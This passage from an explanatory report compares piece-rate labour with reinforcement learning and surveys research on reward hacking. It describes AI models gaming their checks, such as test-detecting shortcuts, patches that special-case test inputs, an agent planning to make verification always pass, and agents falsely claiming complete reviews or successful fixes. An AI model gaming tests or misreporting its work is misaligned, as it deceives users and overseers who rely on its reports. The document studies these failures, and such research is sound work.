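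The envelope experiment conflicts with the Chinese one less than it first seems to. Workers on the piece rate finished 13 envelopes an hour, against 14 on the flat wage, a difference that could easily be chance. Because the piece rate didn't make them pack faster, the experiment provides little evidence about piece rates that do make people hurry. The warning also works only while workers don't know how closely the employer checks. The Fujian workers were regular employees in factories with light sampling. Temporary workers who stayed in a job for months might discover that nobody read the records, and would then probably take less care.

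### When quality fell and when it did not

The best-known study of piece rates is probably Edward Lazear's 2000 paper on windshield installers. An earlier version attributed a 20% rise in individual productivity to the switch to piece rates. Quality held up, but as Hong and colleagues point out, installers had to redo faulty work at their own cost, so their earnings depended on quality. Firms can learn from the study how to use a piece rate safely, but it doesn't test what happens when pay ignores quality.

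In other cases pay ignored quality, but someone could observe it. Hossain and List offered quantity bonuses in one of the factories that Hong and colleagues later used, on jobs where managers could see the quality of the work. They found no decline in quality. The bonus gave workers no direct reason to be careful, but as long-term employees they presumably wanted to keep their jobs and stay on good terms with managers.

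A study of academic referees shows the effect of visibility within a single task. Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees for the *Journal of Public Economics* to submit their reports before a deadline, and the referees became much faster. According to Hong and colleagues, the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knows their identity, did not suffer. Their reports to the authors, who don't know their identity, became slightly shorter. A shorter report isn't necessarily worse, but the referees seem to have put less effort into the part written for readers who couldn't identify them.

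These studies suggest that quality is most likely to fall when the payment makes people work faster, care takes time they could spend on more units, and they have good reason to believe that nobody will trace bad work to them. The flat-wage workers in Fujian met all three conditions. The envelope packers did not speed up and did not know how closely anyone would check their work. The windshield installers worked faster but paid for their own mistakes.

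This pattern comes from comparing different jobs in different countries, so it is less certain than the result of any one experiment. No study here varies all three conditions in the same workplace. The data-entry experiment with two inspection rates comes closer, because it varies monitoring within one firm.

Hong and colleagues report that, in experiments in Kenya and India, paying teachers for their pupils' performance improved the rewarded results without harming the unrewarded ones. One possible reason, unrelated to visibility, is that the rewarded and unrewarded parts of teaching helped each other, as Holmstrom and Milgrom thought they might.

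Quality may also fall because a piece rate attracts fast but careless people, even if nobody changes how they work. That can't explain the Fujian result, because the study compares the same workers with and without the bonus. In Malawi, Jack (2017) randomly varied piece rates among casual day labourers and found that higher rates raised output entirely through the incentive, not by changing who accepted the work.

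A simple count of the studies that did and didn't find a decline can mislead, because researchers can most easily study quality where firms already record it, and those firms are best placed to prevent a decline. Even if quality held steady in many such workplaces, it could have fallen sharply in workplaces that keep no records, though this evidence doesn't show that such declines are common. The Fujian experiment is valuable because the researchers created a record that the firms' usual checks did not provide. They found a real but moderate decline.

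### Units with nothing in them

The workers described so far mostly produced something, even if they did it badly, but sometimes the easiest way to raise the count is to skip the work entirely. A planting firm can count a planter's output by subtracting the seedlings he brings back from the number it gave him, according to Paarsch and Shearer, so a seedling he dumps in a ditch counts as planted.

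Counting completed questionnaires can't detect an invented survey interview, because the questionnaire looks the same whoever supplied the answers. The unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo existed in the bank's records, so even an accurate count couldn't show that no customer had asked for them.

The pressure at Wells Fargo came from sales targets, which can create a stronger temptation to cheat than a piece rate. A pieceworker who fakes one more unit gets the pay for that unit, while an employee just short of a target may earn a bonus or keep their job by faking one more sale.

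Faking a unit of work saves more effort than doing it carelessly, but it is easier to prove. A packer who wraps jars loosely saves a few seconds, and people can disagree about whether the wrapping was good enough. An interviewer who invents an interview saves the whole visit, but a supervisor can telephone the respondent to check. We would therefore expect workers to fake units when the evidence for each unit comes from the worker and nobody contacts the other person involved. When somebody does, workers have more reason to be careless instead, because carelessness is harder to prove.

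The tree-planting model shows why people who cheat may not cheat on everything. It assumes that the fine rises with the square of the number of badly planted trees, so the fine for twenty bad trees is four times the fine for ten. A planter who cheats throws seedlings away only until the expected fine for one more exceeds the piece rate. Doubling either the chance of detection or the size of the fine halves the number of bad trees. These proportions depend on the assumed formula for the fine, but whenever large-scale cheating is much riskier than occasional cheating, most of the units a firm receives may be genuine, and a small sample may contain no false ones.

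### People who earn by the label

Some piecework goes directly into AI training. Developers need people to label examples, for instance by marking the pedestrians in a photograph or choosing the better of two chatbot answers, and they can pay a fixed sum for each label. Labels are easy to count but harder to check, since developers often request them because nobody has the answer yet.

None of the experiments above involved labelling, so any conclusions about it are inferences. The envelope job is perhaps the most similar, since it involved reading, matching and recording. Its results suggest that new labellers, who don't know how closely anyone will check their work, may be more careful than the multitask model predicts. Labellers who have done thousands of examples without hearing about a mistake are more like the regular workers in Fujian.

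The kind of label should also matter. A developer can mix in photographs whose correct labels it already knows and refuse to pay labellers who get too many of them wrong. This puts labellers in the same position as the windshield installers, as long as they can't tell which photographs are the test. The method works less well when labellers choose between two chatbot answers, because careful people can disagree about which is better. A labeller who always picks the longer answer may look much like one who reads both and prefers detail.

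Higher pay per label would not necessarily help, since it also raises the reward for careless labels. In an experiment by Kim and Slonim, which Hong and colleagues cite, workers on a generous flat wage entered data more accurately, without entering more or less of it. If that carries over to labelling, a developer might get better labels by paying labellers well for their time.

Careless labelling can do more damage than most other careless piecework. A badly wrapped jar affects one customer. But if a developer uses labels to build a model's reward, any habit labellers have of picking the longer answer becomes part of the scoring. Training then rewards the model for length, even on examples no labeller saw.

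## How reinforcement learning strengthens whatever is counted as complete

An AI model in training earns no wage and doesn't get tired, so the multitask model's explanation of falling quality can't apply to it without changes. Any loss of quality has to come from the calculation that uses rewards to update the AI model. For a policy with only three possible outputs, that calculation is short enough to do by hand.

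### One training step

In the earlier example, a policy makes eight attempts at one bug, and three pass all the tests. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The training software subtracts this average from each attempt's reward. The result, called the advantage, is 0.625 for each passing patch and −0.375 for each failing one. Its sign determines whether the output becomes more or less probable, and its size determines by how much.

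Because of the subtraction, an attempt's advantage depends on how it compares with the other attempts at the same task. If one patch in eight passes, its advantage is 0.875, but if seven pass, each of those seven has an advantage of only 0.125. A rare pass therefore changes the model much more than a routine one, whether or not the patch deserved to pass.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This affects how much the model changes on a given task, but not which outputs become more likely.

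A rollout may contain hundreds of edits and commands, but GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in it, as *State2State* (2026) explains. If a passing rollout fixes the bug but also deletes a warning that users rely on, the update makes both edits more likely. Passing rollouts that keep the warning will push against the deletion, but the reward doesn't distinguish the good edit from the bad one.

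### Three outputs, two of them rewarded

Suppose the policy can produce only three outputs for a particular bug. A sound solution, which fixes the bug, has a probability of 0.05. A shortcut, which detects the tests and returns the expected answers, has a probability of 0.20. A failure has a probability of 0.75. Nobody checks the patches except by running the tests, so the sound solution and the shortcut both earn 1, and the failure earns 0.

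The policy holds one number for each output, its log-weight. To get the probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each log-weight and divides by the total. Write p_i for the probability of output i, r_i for its reward, and r̄ for the average reward, in which each output counts according to its probability. The policy-gradient rule is then

change in log-weight of output i = step size × p_i × (r_i − r̄).

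*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule for a policy that mixes several fixed ways of responding, and the same algebra applies to single outputs. The rule describes the average effect over many rollouts, so any one group of eight will differ from it by chance.

Here the average reward is 0.25. With a step size of 1, the changes are

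- sound solution: 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375
- shortcut: 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15
- failure: 0.75 × (−0.25) = −0.1875

and the new probabilities are about 0.057, 0.256 and 0.686. Sound solutions have become more common, but their share of the rewarded outputs has fallen from 20% to about 18%. Further steps of the same size continue the trend:

| Steps | Sound | Shortcut | Failure | Sound share of rewarded outputs |
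|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 20.0% | 75.0% | 20% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 25.6% | 68.6% | 18% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 53.4% | 39.1% | 12% |
| 12 | 4.8% | 88.0% | 7.2% | 5% |

After 12 steps, the policy passes the tests 93% of the time, up from 25%. A developer watching only the average reward would think the training had gone very well, yet the policy now fixes the bug slightly less often than it did at the start. For the first four steps, the sound solution and the shortcut both became more likely as failures became rarer. After that, the sound solution became less likely even though its log-weight kept rising, because the shortcut's log-weight rose faster and the probabilities have to add up to 1.

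### Why the commoner output pulls ahead

The sound solution and the shortcut have the same advantage, 0.75, and differ only in their probability, p_i. The policy produces the shortcut four times as often, so training reinforces it four times as often. That widens the gap between their probabilities, which widens the gap in reinforcement. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two outputs both earn the highest reward, the ratio of the more common one to the rarer one keeps growing. Rad and colleagues find the same pattern in their model of GRPO and call it "winner-take-all".

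Chance also affects which solutions are reinforced, as Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. A sound solution with a probability of 0.05 is missing from about two-thirds of groups of eight, and those groups do not reinforce it. In their toy experiment, three correct outputs started at equal probability, and GRPO still settled on one of them, depending on which had come up more often. When a sound solution and a shortcut start out equally probable, chance may therefore decide which one GRPO settles on.

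Their remedy is a penalty that pushes the accepted outputs towards equal probability. In the three-output example, this would raise the sound solution's share of rewarded outputs to a half. But the penalty doesn't depend on quality either, so with nine shortcuts and one sound solution, the sound one's share would be a tenth.

The widening gap also depends on the training rule. Barzdukas and colleagues note that natural gradient ascent leads to an equation from evolutionary game theory in which the factor p_i drops out of the change in log-weight. The sound solution would then keep exactly 20% of the rewarded outputs, so once failures had disappeared, the policy would fix the bug 20% of the time, four times as often as at the start. That is a much better result, but training would still not have favoured the sound solution over the shortcut.

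Real language models follow neither rule exactly, because they don't hold a separate log-weight for each output. An adjustment that makes one patch more likely also affects thousands of similar patches. The example is a better guide to what the reward fails to distinguish than to how fast a real model would change.

Rad and colleagues report a more encouraging result. In their basic model, wrong solutions die out as long as the tests accept sound solutions more often than wrong ones, and errors in the tests only slow learning. They trained a small model on Python tasks with errors added to the rewards, and the results fitted the prediction. But this assumes that the errors fall at random, so that any given wrong solution earns less on average than a sound one, which is not true of a shortcut that passes every time.

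In the three-output example, the tests at first accept every sound solution and only 21% of the wrong outputs, which looks like a fairly good check. After 12 steps, the same tests accept 92% of the wrong outputs, because nearly all the wrong outputs that remain are shortcuts.

### When unrewarded quality falls

Reinforcement learning doesn't directly reinforce quality that isn't inspected. Suppose two equally probable patches pass the tests, but one has clear code and the other has tangled code. They have the same advantage, so on average the update favors neither. Lochab and colleagues make the more general point that a policy that always produces the same accepted output earns as much reward as one that spreads its attempts over all accepted outputs.

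The packer's wrapping gets worse because wrapping well takes her time and effort. A model has no such burden, so the quality of its work will stay the same unless something else lowers it.

The shortcut may be easier to find, as it is in the example. Returning an expected value can take one line of code, while a real repair may require understanding the whole project. Rad and colleagues point out that training can't strengthen an output whose starting probability is zero. If a policy has no chance of fixing a bug but sometimes finds the shortcut, it can learn only the shortcut from that task.

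*SimHack* (2026) reports, however, that a policy with a higher initial rate of reward hacking doesn't necessarily reach a given level of hacking sooner, and that the same starting policy can reach that level at very different times under different training recipes. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hacking began between step 68 and step 478, depending on which bias in the scoring the model could exploit. It tended to begin earlier when the shortcut often appeared in answers that also did the task properly. This is likely because each rollout has only one advantage value, so a reward for good work also strengthens any shortcut in the same answer.

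Limits on length or computing time can also lower quality. A careful attempt reads more files and runs more checks, so it is more likely to reach the limit before it has a patch to submit, and an unfinished attempt receives no reward. Some developers instead reduce the reward as length increases. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes one such scheme, in which a correct answer receives 1 minus a small amount for each token.

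Suppose a solution counted as complete earns a reward of 1, minus 0.1 for every thousand tokens. A sound solution of 3,000 tokens then earns 0.7, and a shortcut of 1,000 tokens earns 0.9. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in their simple model, every way of responding that earns less than the highest average reward eventually disappears, however common it was at first. The sound solution would therefore disappear even if it started out much more common than the shortcut. Training most resembles the packer's problem in this case, because care uses up something scarce.

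*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty often makes a model perform worse, even though its reward still depends on correct answers. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that suggests search queries. A short response might mean the user's intention was obvious, or that the model had guessed a popular query without using the user's information. Under continued pressure to be brief, with no separate check on quality, the model lost its reasoning before it could learn to keep its queries relevant without reasoning.

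Quality also falls, even when there is plenty of time and tokens, if the same change raises the reward and makes the work worse. For example, a program that gets an input it can't handle might stop with an error message or continue with an invented value. If a test checks only that the program finishes, the program passes only if it continues, though the user would much rather have the error message.

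Training can also strengthen a quality that nobody scores. If writing clear code leads the model to make fewer mistakes, more of the clear patches will pass, and training will make clear code more common. A piece rate helped keep the bricklayer's courses level for much the same reason.

The connection can also change during training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes training as a path through the set of policies a model could have. The proxy reward and the true reward may rise together for a while. When the path reaches the edge of that set, it has to turn, and from then on raising the proxy reward may lower the true one. The smaller the difference in direction between the two rewards, the less likely this is. A developer who sees quality improve early in training therefore can't assume that it will keep improving.

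Barzdukas and colleagues built a deliberately extreme case by teaching a small model to answer as one of two characters, with about equal probability. One character answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. They then rewarded the model only for correct answers to A questions. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same apart from the label, and no reward had depended on the B answers. Training had selected the character that did well on A questions, and that character also refused B questions.

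### When every attempt earns the same

The policy learns nothing from a task if every rollout in the group earns the same reward, because each reward then equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes an exception for training rules that include a KL term, which keeps the policy close to a reference version and still has an effect when the advantages are zero.

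At the start of the three-output example, about one in ten groups of eight attempts consists entirely of failures and has no effect on the policy. After 12 steps, more than half the groups consist entirely of passes, and these have no effect either, whether the passes are sound solutions, shortcuts or a mix. A policy that nearly always takes the shortcut may still occasionally produce a sound solution, but if the other seven attempts in the group are shortcuts, all eight earn a reward of 1 and the sound one is not reinforced.

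Developers usually treat these groups as a waste of computing time. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls the tasks that produce them "zero-variance prompts". One solution is dynamic sampling, used in *State2State*, which draws more groups than needed and keeps only those with both passes and failures. This makes training more efficient, but every comparison it keeps is still between outputs that pass the tests and outputs that fail them.

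Difficult tasks are more worrying. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a sound solution and a 2% chance of producing a shortcut. About 15% of groups of eight attempts will contain a shortcut, and fewer than 1% will contain a sound solution. Nearly all the groups that affect the policy will then reinforce the shortcut relative to failed attempts.

*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) observes that a fixed group size gives easy questions more attempts than they need, while hard ones may produce no correct answer at all. In this example, increasing the attempts at a hard task from eight to 64 raises the chance that a group contains a sound solution to 6%, but it also raises the chance of a shortcut to 73%. The extra attempts therefore make a sound solution more likely to appear without making training more likely to favor it over the shortcut.

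### The boat and the bicycle

One of the best-known early failures involved a reward that counted events. The *CoastRunners* boat circled to hit targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the reward was the game's own score, which OpenAI had assumed would reflect good racing.

The boat circled a lagoon, timing each lap to knock over the same three targets just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

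Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it earned reward while it approached the goal and lost nothing while it retreated. Riding in circles of a certain size is also very stable, which probably made this shortcut easy to find.

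These rewards are closer to a piece rate than a reward for passing tests is. The boat could get more reward by hitting more targets in the same time, and racing left less time for hitting them.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) treats both cases as the same mistake, in which the designer rewards a step towards the goal instead of the goal itself. Designers have good reason to use such rewards, because they can speed up learning. Krakovna and colleagues note that these rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". This means, roughly, that the agent gains reward for any progress on some measure and loses the same amount if that progress is reversed. If Randløv and Alstrøm had penalised the bicycle for moving away from the goal as much as they rewarded it for approaching, a full circle would have earned no net reward.

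The bicycle learned by Sarsa, a method that estimates how much reward each action will lead to, rather than by the policy-gradient rule. A reward that counts the wrong thing can therefore cause trouble under quite different training methods.

Today's cases involve language models, the subject of the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned from a great deal of human-written code, including code in which people took shortcuts. Some shortcuts may therefore be fairly probable before the model has received any reward.

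## What models do when completions are thinly checked

In the three-output example, a shortcut displaced sound work, but the starting probabilities were invented. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained real models on the same tasks with two rewards, one of which checked the models' programs much more thoroughly.

### Three tests or a hundred

The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 tests per task for the same exercises. Zhang rewarded one copy of a small coding model for passing the original tests and another for passing the larger set. Both copies trained for 400 steps on the same 250 exercises, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds. Zhang then used large sets of extra tests to score both copies on 292 exercises that neither had trained on.

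The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. During training, the short tests accepted about 59% of its attempts, while the longer tests accepted about 50% of the attempts by the copy trained on them. The thin check inflated the reward by the difference, 8.37 percentage points. On the new exercises, however, the copy trained with the longer tests was ahead by only 0.20 points, which could easily be chance. Zhang puts the upper limit on the true gap at 0.75 points.

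The five runs with the short tests produced 32,000 attempts. In 2,821 of them, the program passed the short tests but failed the longer ones. These false positives made up about 9% of all attempts and 15% of the rewarded ones.

Some of the 2,821 programs were not actually wrong, because the longer tests are faulty too. Some tests reject correct code, and others use inputs that the exercise rules out. Zhang classified every program under written rules and found that 1,342 of them (47.57%) were wrong. This share fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48% as Zhang added rules for excusing programs that had failed because of faulty tests. It is still rather uncertain, with an interval of 36% to 61%, because the false positives come disproportionately from a few exercises. Two other small models had shares of 45% and 63%, though Zhang audited the second less thoroughly.

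About 7% of the rewarded attempts in the main runs therefore contained real bugs. A developer who judged progress by the training reward would have overestimated the model, but rewarding the buggy attempts hardly made it worse.

### Errors the models already made

If training had taught the model to exploit the short tests, false positives should have become more common. They made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts early in training and 15.2% at the end, a difference within the range of chance.

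Zhang also sampled programs from the models before any training. On 9 of the 11 exercises with the most persistent false positives, the untrained models' false positives gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. (A different way of averaging gives 7 of 11.) On the exercise with the most such cases, the 55 genuinely wrong programs were all different, so the model had not settled on one trick. Zhang searched for code that recognised the tests or interfered with them and found none.

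Zhang concludes that the short tests selected errors the models already made. Similarly, a firm that pays a clumsy packer for badly wrapped boxes may be failing to notice her mistakes rather than teaching her to wrap badly.

The reward did not reliably favour sound programs. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so the update could only reinforce programs that fail the longer tests. Among groups with both passes and failures, only 15% contained a sound solution on the leakiest exercises, where nearly every rewarded program was a false positive, compared with 99% on exercises with no detected leak.

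One reason the false positives didn't multiply may be that the model had little practice on any one exercise. Zhang's counts imply that each run made 6,400 attempts, in 800 groups of eight, so a given exercise came up only about three times. In the three-output example, the shortcut took over only after a dozen large steps on a single bug. Training also didn't change the models much. Both copies improved by less than three points on new exercises, so there was little improvement that a bad reward could have reduced.

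Zhang extended training to 800 steps with the two other models and again found no growth in false positives. The data were good enough to rule out a moderate rise for one model but not the other. The longer runs also reused the same 250 exercises.

Training on the short tests may have done some harm on exercises where those tests leaked at all. On the 47 new exercises where Zhang had detected a leak, the main model did 1.6 points worse if it had trained on the short tests. The leakiest of these showed no difference, but the untrained model never solved most of them, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Zhang looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and one of the other models did better if it had trained on the short tests.

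The experiment provides little evidence about large models or long training runs, and Zhang makes no claims about them. A model that rarely solves an exercise in an unexpected way will rarely find a clever way to fool its tests. A larger model working for hours on a software project can read the test files, change its environment and try many more approaches, so it may find shortcuts that a small model writing a ten-line function never would.

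### When false positives do damage

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A checker's errors are random if every wrong answer is equally likely to earn the reward. They are systematic if that likelihood depends on something in the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Systematic errors are the only kind a policy can learn to exploit, for example by producing the keyword.

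Rad and colleagues' theory that wrong solutions die out when the checker is reasonably good covers only random checker errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models, with roughly 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models got about 20% of the sums right at first and about 90% after training with an accurate checker. Egashira and colleagues then built specific faults into the checker and tracked how often the answers were actually correct.

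Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker rewarded a random 20% of wrong answers, or rejected a random half of the right ones, the models still reached a similar level.

Systematic false positives did lasting harm. One faulty checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about training step 50, nearly every attempt earned the reward, leaving almost nothing to learn from, and accuracy levelled off well below 90%. Another checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The models learned to start with "Certainly!" and then usually did the sum properly, but their accuracy also stopped improving too early.

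Rewarding the word "python" was far worse, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The models learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by a made-up result, instead of just adding the word to an otherwise normal answer. In one example, the model answered −33.0534 to the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common a rewarded habit is at the start of training and whether it tends to accompany right answers. A common habit that accompanies wrong answers can ruin the model, while one that accompanies right answers leads only to a plateau. A rare habit that accompanies wrong answers usually fades, because the checker also rewards right answers, which seldom contain it.

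The checker's initial error rate was therefore a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, so that it accepted near misses only above the true value or only below it. The new checker initially made fewer mistakes, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because it pushed all their answers in one direction.

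The models also found ways round a checker that was too strict. When it rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Training took longer in both cases, but both models still improved at the maths problems.

Zhang's false positives were persistent too, yet the two studies had different results. The most likely reason is that one trick worked on every question in the arithmetic experiment, so each reward for writing "python" made the word more probable on all later questions. By contrast, a gap in the tests for one MBPP exercise lets certain wrong solutions to that exercise pass, and learning them is of little use on the next. The arithmetic models also had about 70 points of accuracy to gain, so they had much more to lose from a reward that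 stopped distinguishing good answers from bad.

If this is right, thin checks are most dangerous when the same weakness affects many tasks. Nobody would deliberately reward the word "python", but a developer might use the same model to grade thousands of different answers. Egashira and colleagues cite evidence that a single token can change the scores such models give.

### How many tasks accept wrong work

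Faults like these matter only if real training tasks have them. Rajan examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs from real software projects. For each task, Rajan gave a language model the bug's description, the tests that a fix had to pass and the beginning of the real fix, and asked it to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the real fix on the same inputs to see whether they behaved differently.

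Claude Sonnet 4 got such a patch accepted on 22.4% of the tasks, and the more capable Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. One patch skipped the fix only when one of two particular test functions was running. Many of the differences were less serious, but on about 22% of the tasks Sonnet 5.5 produced a patch that behaved differently on an input mentioned in the bug description.

Rajan points out that these percentages depend on both the tests and the attacker. The same tests can therefore become a thinner check as models improve.

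The figures show how many tasks could accept bad work from a model told to produce it. To find out how often bad work is accepted without such instructions, Rajan examined patches that had entered a coding model's training data by passing their tests. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the real fix, 61% behaved differently from it on some input, and 19% did so on an input that the bug description covered. Most of those differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of the results. On review, 6.9% of the 873 were judged to be wrong fixes, including the login patch described earlier.

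Some of the other wrong fixes look like shortcuts and some like ordinary mistakes. One patch checked for the random numbers that the tests used and returned answers from a built-in table. Another loaded only 400 of a program's 589 components for reading different programming languages. It would be hard to tell from the patches alone how the model arrived at either.

In two other collections of training data, Rajan found wrong fixes in 5.4% and 2.3% of the patches checked. Language models did all the reviewing, and two reviews of the first collection disagreed often enough to put its share anywhere between 6.4% and 10.5%. The projects also weren't a random sample. Still, although wrong fixes can pass in 58% of tasks, perhaps only 2% to 10% of patches were wrong fixes that passed. This suggests that most passing work is sound when nobody has asked the model to cheat.

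*TestJack* (2026) gives a less reassuring figure for benchmark results. It generates extra tests for requirements that a patch may have missed and keeps only those that the reference solution passes. According to Rajan, it rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks. This rate isn't directly comparable with the one from Rajan's audit because the tasks, models and standards all differ.

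One example that *TestJack* classes as reward hacking comes from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The task was to move users' notes from one book record to another, keeping any note that conflicted with an existing one and moving the rest. The official test had only one note to move, which conflicted, so it could check that the program didn't delete that note but not that it would still move any notes that didn't conflict.

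Tests can also reject valid fixes. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from the SWE-Gym training set and judged that the tests for 1,091 of them, or 48%, reject a valid fix. For each of the 1,091, the audit ran an alternative fix and confirmed that the tests rejected it. Language models judged whether the alternative was reasonable, and the two model families used agreed on 963 of the 1,091.

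In the arithmetic experiments, such errors slowed training but didn't ruin it. They may do more harm in real software tasks, because the model may have no way to find out which of several valid fixes will pass the tests.

### Qualities that the tests leave out

A correct patch can still be slow, insecure or hard to understand. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the speed, security or readability of code written by language models. Only 70 of the studies measured a quality other than the one they targeted.

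The review includes 124 studies that changed the models through training. Of these, 114 measured whether the code still worked, but only 15 measured another quality that the training had not targeted. Researchers therefore know very little about whether training for speed, for example, makes code harder to read, which is the kind of trade-off the multitask model describes.

There is better evidence that working code is often insecure. In BaxBench, a benchmark of programs that run on web servers, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. Kadam found that the strongest current agents write working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, which uses tasks from real software projects.

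Code can also deteriorate as an agent keeps adding to it. SlopCodeBench has agents repeatedly extend their own programs, and in 77% of the recorded runs, the structure of the code got worse. Asking for good quality improved the code at the start but didn't slow its decline.

None of this proves that rewards for passing tests lowered the quality of the code. In an early study that Kadam cites, about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot had security weaknesses. The first version of Copilot appeared in 2021, well before developers commonly trained models on test results. Models also learn from human code, which has many faults. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to compare the same model's code before and after training on a reward that ignores security.

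Kadam's own comparison of thirteen current models is evidence against a general decline in qualities that the tests don't check. The more capable models wrote code that was more secure and easier to maintain, though not more efficient. Their developers may have trained them for security and maintainability as well, or these qualities may come with general ability, just as the bricklayer who worked fast also laid level courses.

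Automatic measures of quality make poor rewards by themselves. Kadam describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model only for code quality, and it learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. Such programs can score well because empty code has no security holes and is easy to read. In another study, human reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had passed an automatic code analyser.

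A correctness test rules out the empty program but not the shortcut. Kadam also cites a training run on a frontier model in which the agent planned to "circumvent the tests by making verify always return true". Zhang found nothing like this in the small models, which is another reason not to assume that large models behave the same way.

### When the evidence is the model's own report

Many tasks have no test suite. If a user asks an agent to review a folder of documents, its final message is usually the main evidence that it did. Smyth and colleagues built a set of tasks called OverclaimBench to find out how accurate these messages are.

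Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models over 1,140 runs. In each run, an agent had to review a set of files in one of five scenarios, such as checking mathematical proofs or auditing a billing system for security problems. The files all fit within the model's context window, the tools worked, and nobody pressured the agent to finish. The prompt also asked the agent to explain how it had scoped the review. The researchers then used the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened.

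A file counted as covered if a single line found only in that file had reached the agent or one of its subagents (helpers an agent can start to do part of the work). Even by this very low standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs.

| What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
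| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4% misled the user, either by claiming to be complete or by not mentioning the gap. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5's reports either disclosed the gap or falsely claimed to be complete, while Grok-4.6's usually did not mention the gap and made few explicit false claims. A language model sorted the final reports into these categories, but the list of missed files came directly from the record.

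Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the material, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. Agents covered more of the files when the instructions required them to use subagents, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete remained misleading.

This looks a lot like the survey interviewer who asks the easily checked questions and invents the rest, but the reason may be different. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training could be responsible, citing research in which reinforcement learning made models more sensitive to what they believed a grader would reward. OverclaimBench didn't test that conjecture, since the experiment used finished models and didn't vary their training. Other possible causes are that an agent passes on a subagent's false claim without checking it, or that it describes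 the review it planned instead of the one it carried out.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew on recorded conversations from programmers' ordinary use of coding agents and compared 435 reports with what the agents had done. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. This standard is broader than overclaiming because it also covers faulty technical explanations and misread results.

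In one conversation, a user complained that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the change would ensure the tables existed, though it had no evidence that the change worked. When the user restarted the program, the same errors appeared. The new routine had thrown away every database command because each one began with a comment.

Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success. Such overstatements are probably less common among all false claims, because users quickly notice when something doesn't work but may never notice a wrong explanation. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with a disputed report.

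They too raise the possibility that training encourages false reports. A grader that gives credit for a stated achievement without looking at the record rewards the report instead of the work. Their best example is Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what a computer would display after an agent's command. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from a grading model without making the predictions more accurate. Another model, SALMON, added comments to its answers describing them as helpful or perfect.

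Such tricks don't fool every grader. In one experiment that Yang and colleagues mention, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. The risk of rewarding reports therefore depends on how closely the grader checks them against the work.

### Paying the same for a true report and a false one

The reward also may not depend at all on what the agent reports. In the *EnvOpt* audio-clip case, an agent that falsely claimed a delivery and one that admitted its error both earned full reward, because both later completed the task properly.

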